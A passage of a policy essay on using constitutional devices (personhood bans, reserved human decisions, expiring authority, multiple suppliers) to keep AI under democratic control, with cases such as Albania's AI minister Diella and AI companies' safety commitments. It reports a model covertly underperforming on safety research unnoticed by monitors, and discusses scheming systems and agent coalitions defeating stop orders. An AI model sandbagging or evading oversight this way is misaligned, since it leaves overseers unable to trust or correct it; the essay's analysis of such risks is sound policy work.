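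An AI system without legal personality cannot own property or sign contracts, but a company can. If a company's directors always approved what an AI system proposed, the system would effectively control the company's assets. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. At present, a company's directors and shareholders can overrule the system, so ownership gives AI lasting power only if they cannot or will not overrule it.

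All five channels are open in all three cases. A scheming AI system, an ambitious minister and an overworked department could each produce the same contracts and signatures, so a guardian that examined one contract would learn little about which danger it faced, or whether it faced any.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had launched that January as a chatbot to help people use the government's online services. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella and gave it no powers of its own, Tirana Times (2025) reported. When Rama presented the system to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

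Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, with two judges dissenting.

The court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), contains a broad principle. The use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and it cannot change who is accountable for them. But the judges then found that none of three procedures allowed them to review the decrees:

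- The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to any such dispute or directly affected by one.
- It can examine whether a constitutional office-holder is eligible, but Diella is not an office-holder.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement. The rules on ministers' eligibility and on conflicts between offices therefore do not apply to it. The dissenters, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

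The majority's description of Diella is convincing, and it prevents the government from claiming that a program can hold a minister's powers. But it leaves a gap, because the rules for ministers don't apply to a program that influences decisions without holding office. If Rama approved every result Diella produced, the law would still treat him as the person deciding. The opposition had enough deputies to bring a case, but the court's ruling left them with no procedure for bringing this one.

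Diella seems to have little power so far. In February, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that it was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. By August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the plan was for it to evaluate tenders "eventually", but the government had not fully explained how. The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her face and voice, which she says she licensed only for the original chatbot. The government denies any misuse.

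The more serious problem concerns the National Agency for Information Society, which developed and runs Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director, and more than €40 million in assets has been ordered seized, though nobody had been indicted by August. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, but the allegations show why it matters who runs such a system. *New York Times: Diella's creators accused of corruption*, a New York Times article republished by Alfapress, raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence. A company that lost a rigged tender would then have to challenge a result that the government had advertised as incorruptible.

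Rama has continued to defend Diella, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

### Commitments that outlast their makers

Albanians can still vote Rama out and switch Diella off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses how AI could make a regime's commitments close to permanent, which might make that kind of correction impossible. Human regimes change partly because officials lose faith, rivals conspire, rulers die and handpicked successors choose different policies. A ruler who replaced officials with copies of one AI system could give them all the same instructions, which could remain in force after the ruler's death.

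The same technology could also enforce a good constitution. An AI guardian with fixed instructions would protect elections without tiring or taking bribes, but it would enforce the drafters' mistakes just as reliably. Bangladesh recovered from its self-serving eternity clause partly because judges and protesters could change their minds about the government that enacted it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a four-year parliamentary term would contain forty years' worth of change, and a court case as long as the second attempt to ban the NPD would span thirty. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis, sped up by the same factor, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have been much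 riskier. Delay is one of the main tools of constitutional precommitment, but a compulsory wait between two votes is less useful if the facts have completely changed by the second vote. The paper therefore recommends building institutions before they are needed and warns against leaving every problem to future AI.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have argued publicly about whether people should ever hand such decisions to AI. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive,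 Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

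Amodei's distinction works well for a car journey but less well for public administration. Scoring one tender is a task, but a system that scores every tender in the country strongly influences which companies survive. Wang and Altman's principle has a similar weakness, because a person can remain formally in charge while approving whatever the system recommends. All three run or help to run companies that sell AI for such tasks, so their agreement that humans should stay in control does not settle how much work governments should hand over.

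### How quickly it could happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower transition. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume this will end in superintelligence, and they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

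Albania appointed the AI system Diella within a few days, but more than a year later the government still had not shown how Diella would judge a tender. Much of governing involves open-ended questions, such as how to balance a new hospital against lower taxes, whose answers can't be checked like a proof. If AI remains weaker at such questions, ministers have a good reason to keep deciding them themselves.

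This objection is stronger against the idea of a century's progress in a decade than against gradual disempowerment, which requires no sudden jump in capability. Officials may also rely on a system before it is trustworthy, because it is cheap or because following it protects them from blame.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A ministry could become more resilient by keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI system, or by using a second supplier so that officials can compare the two systems' results. Such measures would help in all three cases because they do not require officials to find out whether anyone is trying to seize power. They also cost money every year, and a government that has seen no failure will be tempted to cut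 them.

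## Applying the constitutional devices to AI systems

A government that wants to keep trained staff and second suppliers through years without a failure may have to bind itself in advance. Some proposals for doing this borrow explicitly from constitutional law. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) compares bans on AI in certain decisions to constitutional limits on government, and expiry dates for AI authority to expiry dates for emergency powers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) compares dividing control over computing to dividing an army so that no faction can stage a coup. More specific comparisons with party bans, eternity clauses and term limits go beyond these papers, and each holds only in part.

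### Keeping AI systems out of office and ownership

The closest counterpart to a party ban is denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets humans and companies own property, sign contracts and sue. Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI this status, declare that it cannot be conscious, or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four have become law.

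| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" in general terms |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No public body may grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law, signed April 2026 | Excludes AI from the definition of a legal person |
| Oklahoma | House approved it 94–2, March 2026 | Denies AI personhood |
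| Ohio | In a House committee | Also bars AI from company office and from owning property |
| Missouri | Bill | Nearly the same as Ohio's |
| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability |

The count of four is generous, because North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and kept only a definition (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) records that the governor had signed it. LexBlog reported the Oklahoma vote, and James (2026) reported the Kentucky proposal in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

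Protecting democracy was seldom the sponsors' main aim. Liebman recounts that the Idaho representative behind the first law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

Utah's law has the clearest trigger. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a public body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, animals, plants, land, weather and several other things. The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) extend the ban to the rights and duties of non-human persons such as companies, so the state could not give an AI system a company's status either. The section names no one to enforce the ban. The ban also applies to the courts and the legislature, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory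 Relief* (2025), which asks a court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional. A court enforcing the ban would therefore be bound by it too. The legislature can also repeal the statute by an ordinary vote and then grant personhood by another, the same two-step route that gets around an entrenched clause that does not protect itself.

Existing companies offer an easier way around bans on AI personhood. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. The company is the legal person, so the AI system that runs it needs no legal recognition of its own. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, so such a company could probably do business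 in Utah without breaking that state's law on AI personhood.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is meant to close this gap. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company and void any such appointment. An AI system could not own or control property, and the assets it generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm it caused, and calling a system "aligned" would not excuse them. A summary from the Missouri House describes nearly identical provisions. The Ohio House lists the Ohio bill as still before the technology committee.

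These provisions would make it harder for an AI system to build up wealth in its own name, and they would ensure that there is somebody to sue. But a company could appoint a human director who approves everything the system proposes. Albania's constitutional judges faced a similar problem in the Diella case, where the prime minister remained formally responsible. When a court bans a party, the party's deputies lose their votes, but an AI system barred from office can still write what the office-holder signs.

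California has tried to regulate human sign-off on employment decisions. Its No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed in September (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026), prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker afterwards (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). According to the headline of Hale's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), AI can no longer fire people on its own. But it can still do nearly all the work, so the protection depends on how much checking counts as corroboration.

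### Decisions that only people may make

The nearest equivalent of an eternity clause is a rule that bars officials from handing certain decisions to a machine, even if the machine would probably decide well.

The best-known example is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress endorsed a similar principle in its annual defence act, as a statement of policy. It is very clear when these commitments apply, but no court can enforce them, and a later president could abandon both.

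They also leave AI free to shape what a president sees before deciding. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. He could overrule the system because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer who had learned everything from that system might have had no reason to doubt it.

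The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to preserve that kind of judgement. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, hiring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. National regulators enforce these duties, and the EU can amend them through its ordinary legislative procedure.

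Oversight takes time. An official who must review 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If 5% of them are wrong and the official notices one mistake in five, the official will approve eight wrong recommendations a day. A regulator could test the oversight by inserting cases with known mistakes and counting how many the official catches, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens.

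Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to refuse to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in this rule, in a case against SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company whose score had led a bank to refuse a woman a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even though the bank made the final choice.

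The SCHUFA ruling goes further than the Albanian one because it considers how much the machine's output influenced the decision, not only who signed it. People who have lost a loan or a benefit also have a clear reason to invoke the rule. But it protects individuals only against decisions about themselves, so nobody can use it to challenge an AI system's influence on a tax law or a defence plan.

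Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would go beyond a right to object and prohibit AI from deciding matters that require "irreducibly human judgment", such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. They would also require a human override in other high-stakes areas. A prohibition is harder to erode than a duty of oversight, because a judge breaks it simply by asking a system for a sentence. Drafters would need to specify whether the judge may ask for a summary of the evidence or a list of similar cases, since either could lead the judge to a particular sentence.

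Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, start from authorisation. They regard the allocation of welfare or housing by algorithm as an act of government, which needs lawful authority like any other. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they propose three principles:

- the people's representatives must lawfully delegate any public power that an AI system exercises;
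- communities such as tribal governments and tenant councils may accept or refuse such systems within their own areas;
- individuals may resist a system that intrudes on their conscience, and a credible threat of intrusion is enough.

Requiring a statute before officials adopt a powerful system would force a public debate, and it resembles the Basic Law's limits on delegating law-making. But the Reichstag authorised Hitler's cabinet to legislate, so legislative consent protects little unless the powers legislators may give away are also limited. Letting communities refuse a system adds a second set of applicants, and allows a tenant council to act without first proving that the system has harmed anyone. The right of individual resistance is broader than the German one, which arises only when no other remedy is available. Courts would have to decide which of many objections to automated administration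 concern conscience.

### Authority that expires

*The Digital Gorilla* also proposes that an AI system's authority to make decisions should lapse unless someone renews it. Like a term limit, an expiry date is easy to check, and nobody has to prove that the system is dangerous. It also removes the need to find an applicant, since the authority ends if nobody acts.

Unlike a term limit, which removes even a successful president, an authorisation can be renewed forever. Renewal has become routine for American national emergencies. Each lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. The president both uses the emergency powers and decides whether to keep them. Sahoo and Shenk recommend that emergency roles for AI be renewed only by someone other than the official who uses the power.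 For a ministry's AI system, that could be a parliamentary committee with an opposition chair.

Even an independent committee will find it hard to refuse renewal if the ministry can no longer work without the system, because refusing would leave benefits unpaid. One remedy is to require the ministry, before each vote, to run part of its work without the system for two weeks and publish the delays and mistakes. A ministry that failed this trial would get a short extension to train staff instead of another full term.

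Suppliers could also try to restart the count, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia, by arguing that their latest model is a new system with a fresh four-year term. Frequent updates would make this argument easy to repeat. The limit should therefore apply to a supplier and its affiliates for a given task, rather than to a model version.

### More than one supplier

Governments can also divide the work among suppliers, so that no company or system controls all of it. If one supplier failed or made unacceptable demands, another could take over. A procurement law could require this division for any system above a certain value and entitle losing bidders and the state auditor to complain.

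The benefit depends on the suppliers making different mistakes. Suppose each of two systems misses 10% of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of fraudulent claims get past both. If half of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same training data, about 5% get past both. If the two suppliers are reselling the same model, 10% get past both, and the ministry has paid for a second system that catches no additional fraud.

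Sahoo and Shenk think dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. In their hypothetical system of five AI agents, no agent acting alone could defeat a lawful order to stop, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of one or more agents could. The example shows why a regulator who approves each system separately can miss what the systems can do together. It is not evidence of how often such failures occur, because Sahoo and Shenk worked it out on paper and did not test real agents. They would concentrate diversity on the independent evidence and recovery procedures that officials need when something goes wrong, because diversity everywhere is expensive and can slow a legitimate response.

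A state can also build its own systems. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies. This would weaken a company that wanted to dictate terms, but state ownership would also make it easier for a minister to misuse AI. Public systems would therefore need divided control as well, for instance between the ministry that uses them and an agency that answers to parliament.

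### A ministry that adopts an adviser in six steps

Suppose a housing ministry in an EU country adopts an AI system over six years. The ministry begins with 60 people who can do the work without the system. The country denies AI legal personhood, applies EU law in full, makes AI authority expire after four years and requires a second supplier.

| Step | What the system does | Trained staff left | Rules that act |
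|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts memos, which officials edit | 55 | None |
| 2 | Selects and summarises evidence for the minister | 49 | None |
| 3 | Scores grant applications from poor households; officials sign | 42 | EU oversight duties; possibly data-protection law |
| 4 | Decides small grants itself | 34 | Data-protection law, unless a statute allows it |
| 5 | Takes over remaining casework under a new five-year contract | 27 | Expiry and second-supplier rules |
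| 6 | Divides the budget among programmes; the minister presents it | 21 | None |

The ban on personhood never applies, because the system holds no office, owns nothing and signs nothing. The second step may be the most important of the early ones, since the minister now learns about housing mainly from what the system selects. But the AI Act does not list selecting evidence or drafting memos as high-risk uses, and neither task is a decision about an individual.

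At the third step, the ministry probably has to provide trained overseers, because the list covers systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. A family that loses a grant can rely on the SCHUFA ruling if officials follow the scores closely. The ministry responds at the fourth step by asking parliament for a statute that allows automated decisions on small grants, with a right to human review. Parliament passes it by an ordinary majority. The statute also meets Mei and Broyde's demand for lawful delegation, at least in form.

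The expiry rule takes effect at the fifth step and gives parliament its best chance to stop the process. The ministry still has 34 people who can do the work that once took 60, so it could manage without the system if it accepted delays while it hired. But the ministry tells parliament that refusing renewal would hold up thousands of grants, and parliament renews. The second-supplier rule achieves little if the ministry buys a licence from another company and hardly uses it.

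The largest transfer of influence comes at the sixth step, where none of the rules applies. A budget is not a decision about one person, budgeting is not on the high-risk list, and both the minister and parliament formally approve the result. Sahoo and Shenk describe a state in which officials "keep signatures" while machines determine which policies are feasible. A rule reserving budgets to elected politicians would not help much, because elected politicians already vote on the budget.

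Cumulative review would have worked better. A rule against losing more than a quarter of the trained staff in one step would never apply, because the biggest single loss is 22%. A rule that the ministry must keep at least 40 of the original 60 would block the fourth step, which would leave 34. The ministry would have to stop at 42 or train more people before going further. The auditor could enforce this rule by counting and testing staff, without having to infer the aims of the system or its supplier.

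Setting the floor at 40 people, rather than the 21 left at the end, means paying for 19 more, or about €1.3 million a year if each costs €70,000. Those people would lose their skills if they had nothing to do, so the ministry could give them a random tenth of all cases to decide by hand. Their decisions would also provide a standard for checking the system.

### When there is no offender

A ministry can drift into dependence without anyone intending it. The staff floor, the expiry date and the reserved decision would still work because, like a term limit, they apply to facts. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose similar society-wide triggers, such as a threshold for market concentration. Such thresholds will sometimes stop harmless projects, since a ministry might reasonably prefer a cheap and accurate system to 40 trained officials. Precommitment usually has this drawback, but it is smaller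 if crossing a threshold triggers a compulsory review instead of a permanent ban.

Legislators can also make somebody responsible for what an AI system does, as Ohio's bill would for harm and Kentucky's for crime. Liability works well when a system injures someone, because the victim has a reason to sue. It does little about dependence, which may make every citizen slightly less able to influence the government without giving any of them a claim worth taking to court.

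### Guardians that use AI themselves

An auditor checking millions of automated decisions will probably use AI. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

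Deliberate failure would be harder to notice. Stix and colleagues consider the possibility that a company unknowingly replaces its safety researchers with a scheming system. An auditor who received a thin report from such a system might conclude that there was little to find.

Guardians can reduce the risk by using a different AI supplier from the body they check, and by planting known faults to see whether their own system reports them. They should repeat this test after every update. They also need some people who can examine a case from the original documents. A constitutional court could let AI search its files but allow only judges and their clerks to read evidence and write judgments. California has adopted a version of this rule for lawyers, who may no longer hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI.

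### Pressure to waive the rules

A country that employs 40 officials where its neighbour employs 21 pays more for the same service, and a company that must have a person check every decision is slower than a competitor that does not have to. Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. If Argentina or Delaware attracted business this way, other jurisdictions might follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the Commission's wider package would "let loose" unsafe systems (Parra-Orlandoni et al.).

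Some waivers will be justified, but the government granting one usually benefits at once, through lower costs or new investment, while the risks fall on its successors. Several constitutions address the same problem by preventing a sitting president from benefiting from a longer term. A legislature could likewise delay any waiver until after the next election. The governing party would then have to plan for being in opposition under the relaxed rule, with its rivals controlling the system.

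This safeguard would be too slow for a real emergency, such as an attack that only automated defences could stop. An emergency waiver could take effect immediately but expire after 30 days unless parliament renewed it with some opposition votes. Neither the safeguard nor the waiver removes competition between countries. The nuclear commitment may last because the United States and China both made it, and because neither gains much from letting a machine decide. Every government has more to gain from breaking a similar commitment on ordinary administration.

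### Deciding before the facts are known

Precommitment works best when the people making it understand the danger, as Ulysses understood the Sirens. Legislators know much less about what AI systems will be like in twenty years. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the AI personhood laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and that none distinguishes today's systems from later ones. An ordinary majority can repeal any of these laws, so the Review overstates their effect when it describes them as closing the question permanently. They may still discourage research. In 1996 the US Congress barred a public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. Congress did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%, and the shortage lasted 24 years.

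The Regulatory Review suggests that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Alternatively, the laws could require legislators to review them if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that knowledge of AI cognition had materially changed.

For a protective rule, a review seems better than an expiry date. If the law expires, companies that dislike it only have to prevent a vote, whereas a review keeps it in force while legislators reconsider it. For grants of power to AI, expiry is the safer default because the power lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. A constitution can thus make it easier to take authority away from an AI system than to give it more.

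Because knowledge about AI is poor, drafters also need to choose carefully what to entrench. A clause stating that AI cannot be conscious would entrench a belief that may be false. A requirement that the state be able to run essential services without any particular AI system is useful whether AI proves safe or dangerous, and it keeps later corrections possible. That requirement should be hard to repeal, but ordinary law can set the exact number of staff and list the restricted tasks.

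### AI systems with interests of their own

Permanent exclusion could be unjust if some AI systems have experiences that matter morally. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. A banned party can usually return by changing its conduct, as Batasuna's supporters did when they rejected violence, but Idaho's and Utah's laws would exclude an AI system regardless of its conduct.

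Hoel and Aguirre reply that today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They argue that even conscious networks would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, which they tie to a single enduring subject, because advanced systems work like swarms. They expect almost any grant of rights to lead to further grants until people lose control, and they recommend that human beings control every AI system. The argument about enduring subjects applies directly to voting. If each copy of a system had a vote, a company could win an election by renting more computers, however rich the copies' inner lives were. The prediction that one right would lead to the next is less certain, since companies have owned property for centuries without gaining the vote.

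*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on personhood. It notes that a status like a company's might give AI systems an incentive to behave safely, but might also let them accumulate resources and power. It advises legislators to keep their options open and deal directly with harms such as children's use of chatbots. This advice is reasonable for consciousness but riskier for ownership, because once AI-run companies hold valuable property, people who profit from them will defend the arrangement, and taking the property back may require compensation.

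The dispute becomes easier if lawmakers separate powers from protections. Hoel and Aguirre themselves distinguish powers such as voting and owning property from protections such as freedom from torture. Liebman describes a "bundle theory" of personhood, under which each of its rights and duties can be considered separately. Animal welfare laws already protect creatures that cannot vote or own land. A legislature could bar AI systems from office and ownership and still forbid gratuitous cruelty to them if evidence of suffering emerged. Ohio's bill declares every AI system "nonsentient", but its rules on company office, property and liability would work just as well without that declaration.

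## Do AI companies keep the commitments that bind them?

Most public rules on AI are proposals or very new, so the promises AI companies have made about their own conduct since 2018 are the nearest available test of precommitment in AI. These promises differ from constitutions because the company usually writes the rule, decides whether it has broken it, and can amend it without anyone else's consent. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

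| Commitment | Trigger | Applicant | Guardian | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Nobody outside | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing, 2018 | A safety-minded rival nears AGI | Nobody outside | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 | A breach of its terms | The attorney general | A San Francisco court | Both parties together |
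| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None needed | The trustees | The trustees | A large majority of shareholders |
| Outside assessors, 2026 | None needed | The assessors | Nobody; assessors can only publish | The company and the assessors |
| Claude's rules on illegitimate power | A request to help seize it | Nobody | The model | Anthropic |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not apply them in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

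Anthropic's policy passed Elster's test for precommitment because it restricted only the company that wrote it. But Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could revise the policy, so the policy did not bind it the way Ulysses was bound when he ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, as many readers had thought. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop central commitments if its competitors did not adopt similar ones.

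Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, according to its version history and current policy page. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
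| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals replace many hard commitments |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gains a role in outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval between tests, so that it would not have to rush them. The change may produce better tests, but it also shows how easily a company can loosen a deadline after missing it.

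The timing of version 2.2 is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply it to a model. The company called the change minor, and few organisations can stop a skilled employee from stealing files. An outside guardian might still have asked why Anthropic recognised the difficulty only when the standard was about to take effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended this general promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept a narrower promise to delay development, which applied only if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

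Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, since a model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show it was dangerous. The second was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone, and a report by the research organisation RAND had described the strictest security level as "currently not possible".

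The first reason is the strongest, because a commitment can't restrain a company if nobody can tell when its trigger has been met. The argument from competition is weaker. Pressure from rivals was the most foreseeable temptation in the industry, and a commitment that gives way to it has failed at its purpose. Anthropic can answer that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, which may be true but was equally true when it made the commitment in 2023.

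Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of fixed barriers. But he gives it credit for changing the rule openly, and for not doing so right before a release that would have broken it. The replacement goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that the company was almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic had set the goal, built the system and run the comparison that showed success.

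### A delay without an obligation

On 19 November 2026 Techkoll, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework shortly before its stock-market flotation (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). On 30 November the company announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks. Amodei said the delay could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

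Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to slow down and proposes a law to limit its speed. Anthropic's delay in releasing its next model shows that a company can restrain itself without a binding rule. It is weak evidence that the company would do so at great cost, because its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The old promise also covered training, but a company that delays a general release can keep training the model and using it internally.

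In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz returns to Anthropic's record and finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Such a mixed record is the usual argument for a rule, because outsiders cannot rely on good conduct that depends on who is in charge and what the company would have to give up that month.

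### OpenAI's charter and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a company that the nonprofit controlled. Its 2018 charter, which ETO AGORA reproduces, promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and no rival could demand that OpenAI keep the promise.

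OpenAI has never acted on the promise, and Euronews (2026) found that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. In the same month, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was dropped without ever having been used. According to Willison (2026), the clause had for years provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Both rules depended on recognising AGI, and more money depends on how AGI is defined as a company gets closer to it.

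The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Levinson's question about why anyone obeys a court also applies to company boards. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal could not last without people willing to keep working under it.

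### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the nonprofit, which would have become a philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety, as the campaigners of Not For Private Gain describe the plan. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise charities. Their attorneys general objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out similar terms in more detail:

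- The nonprofit keeps special "Class N" shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors.
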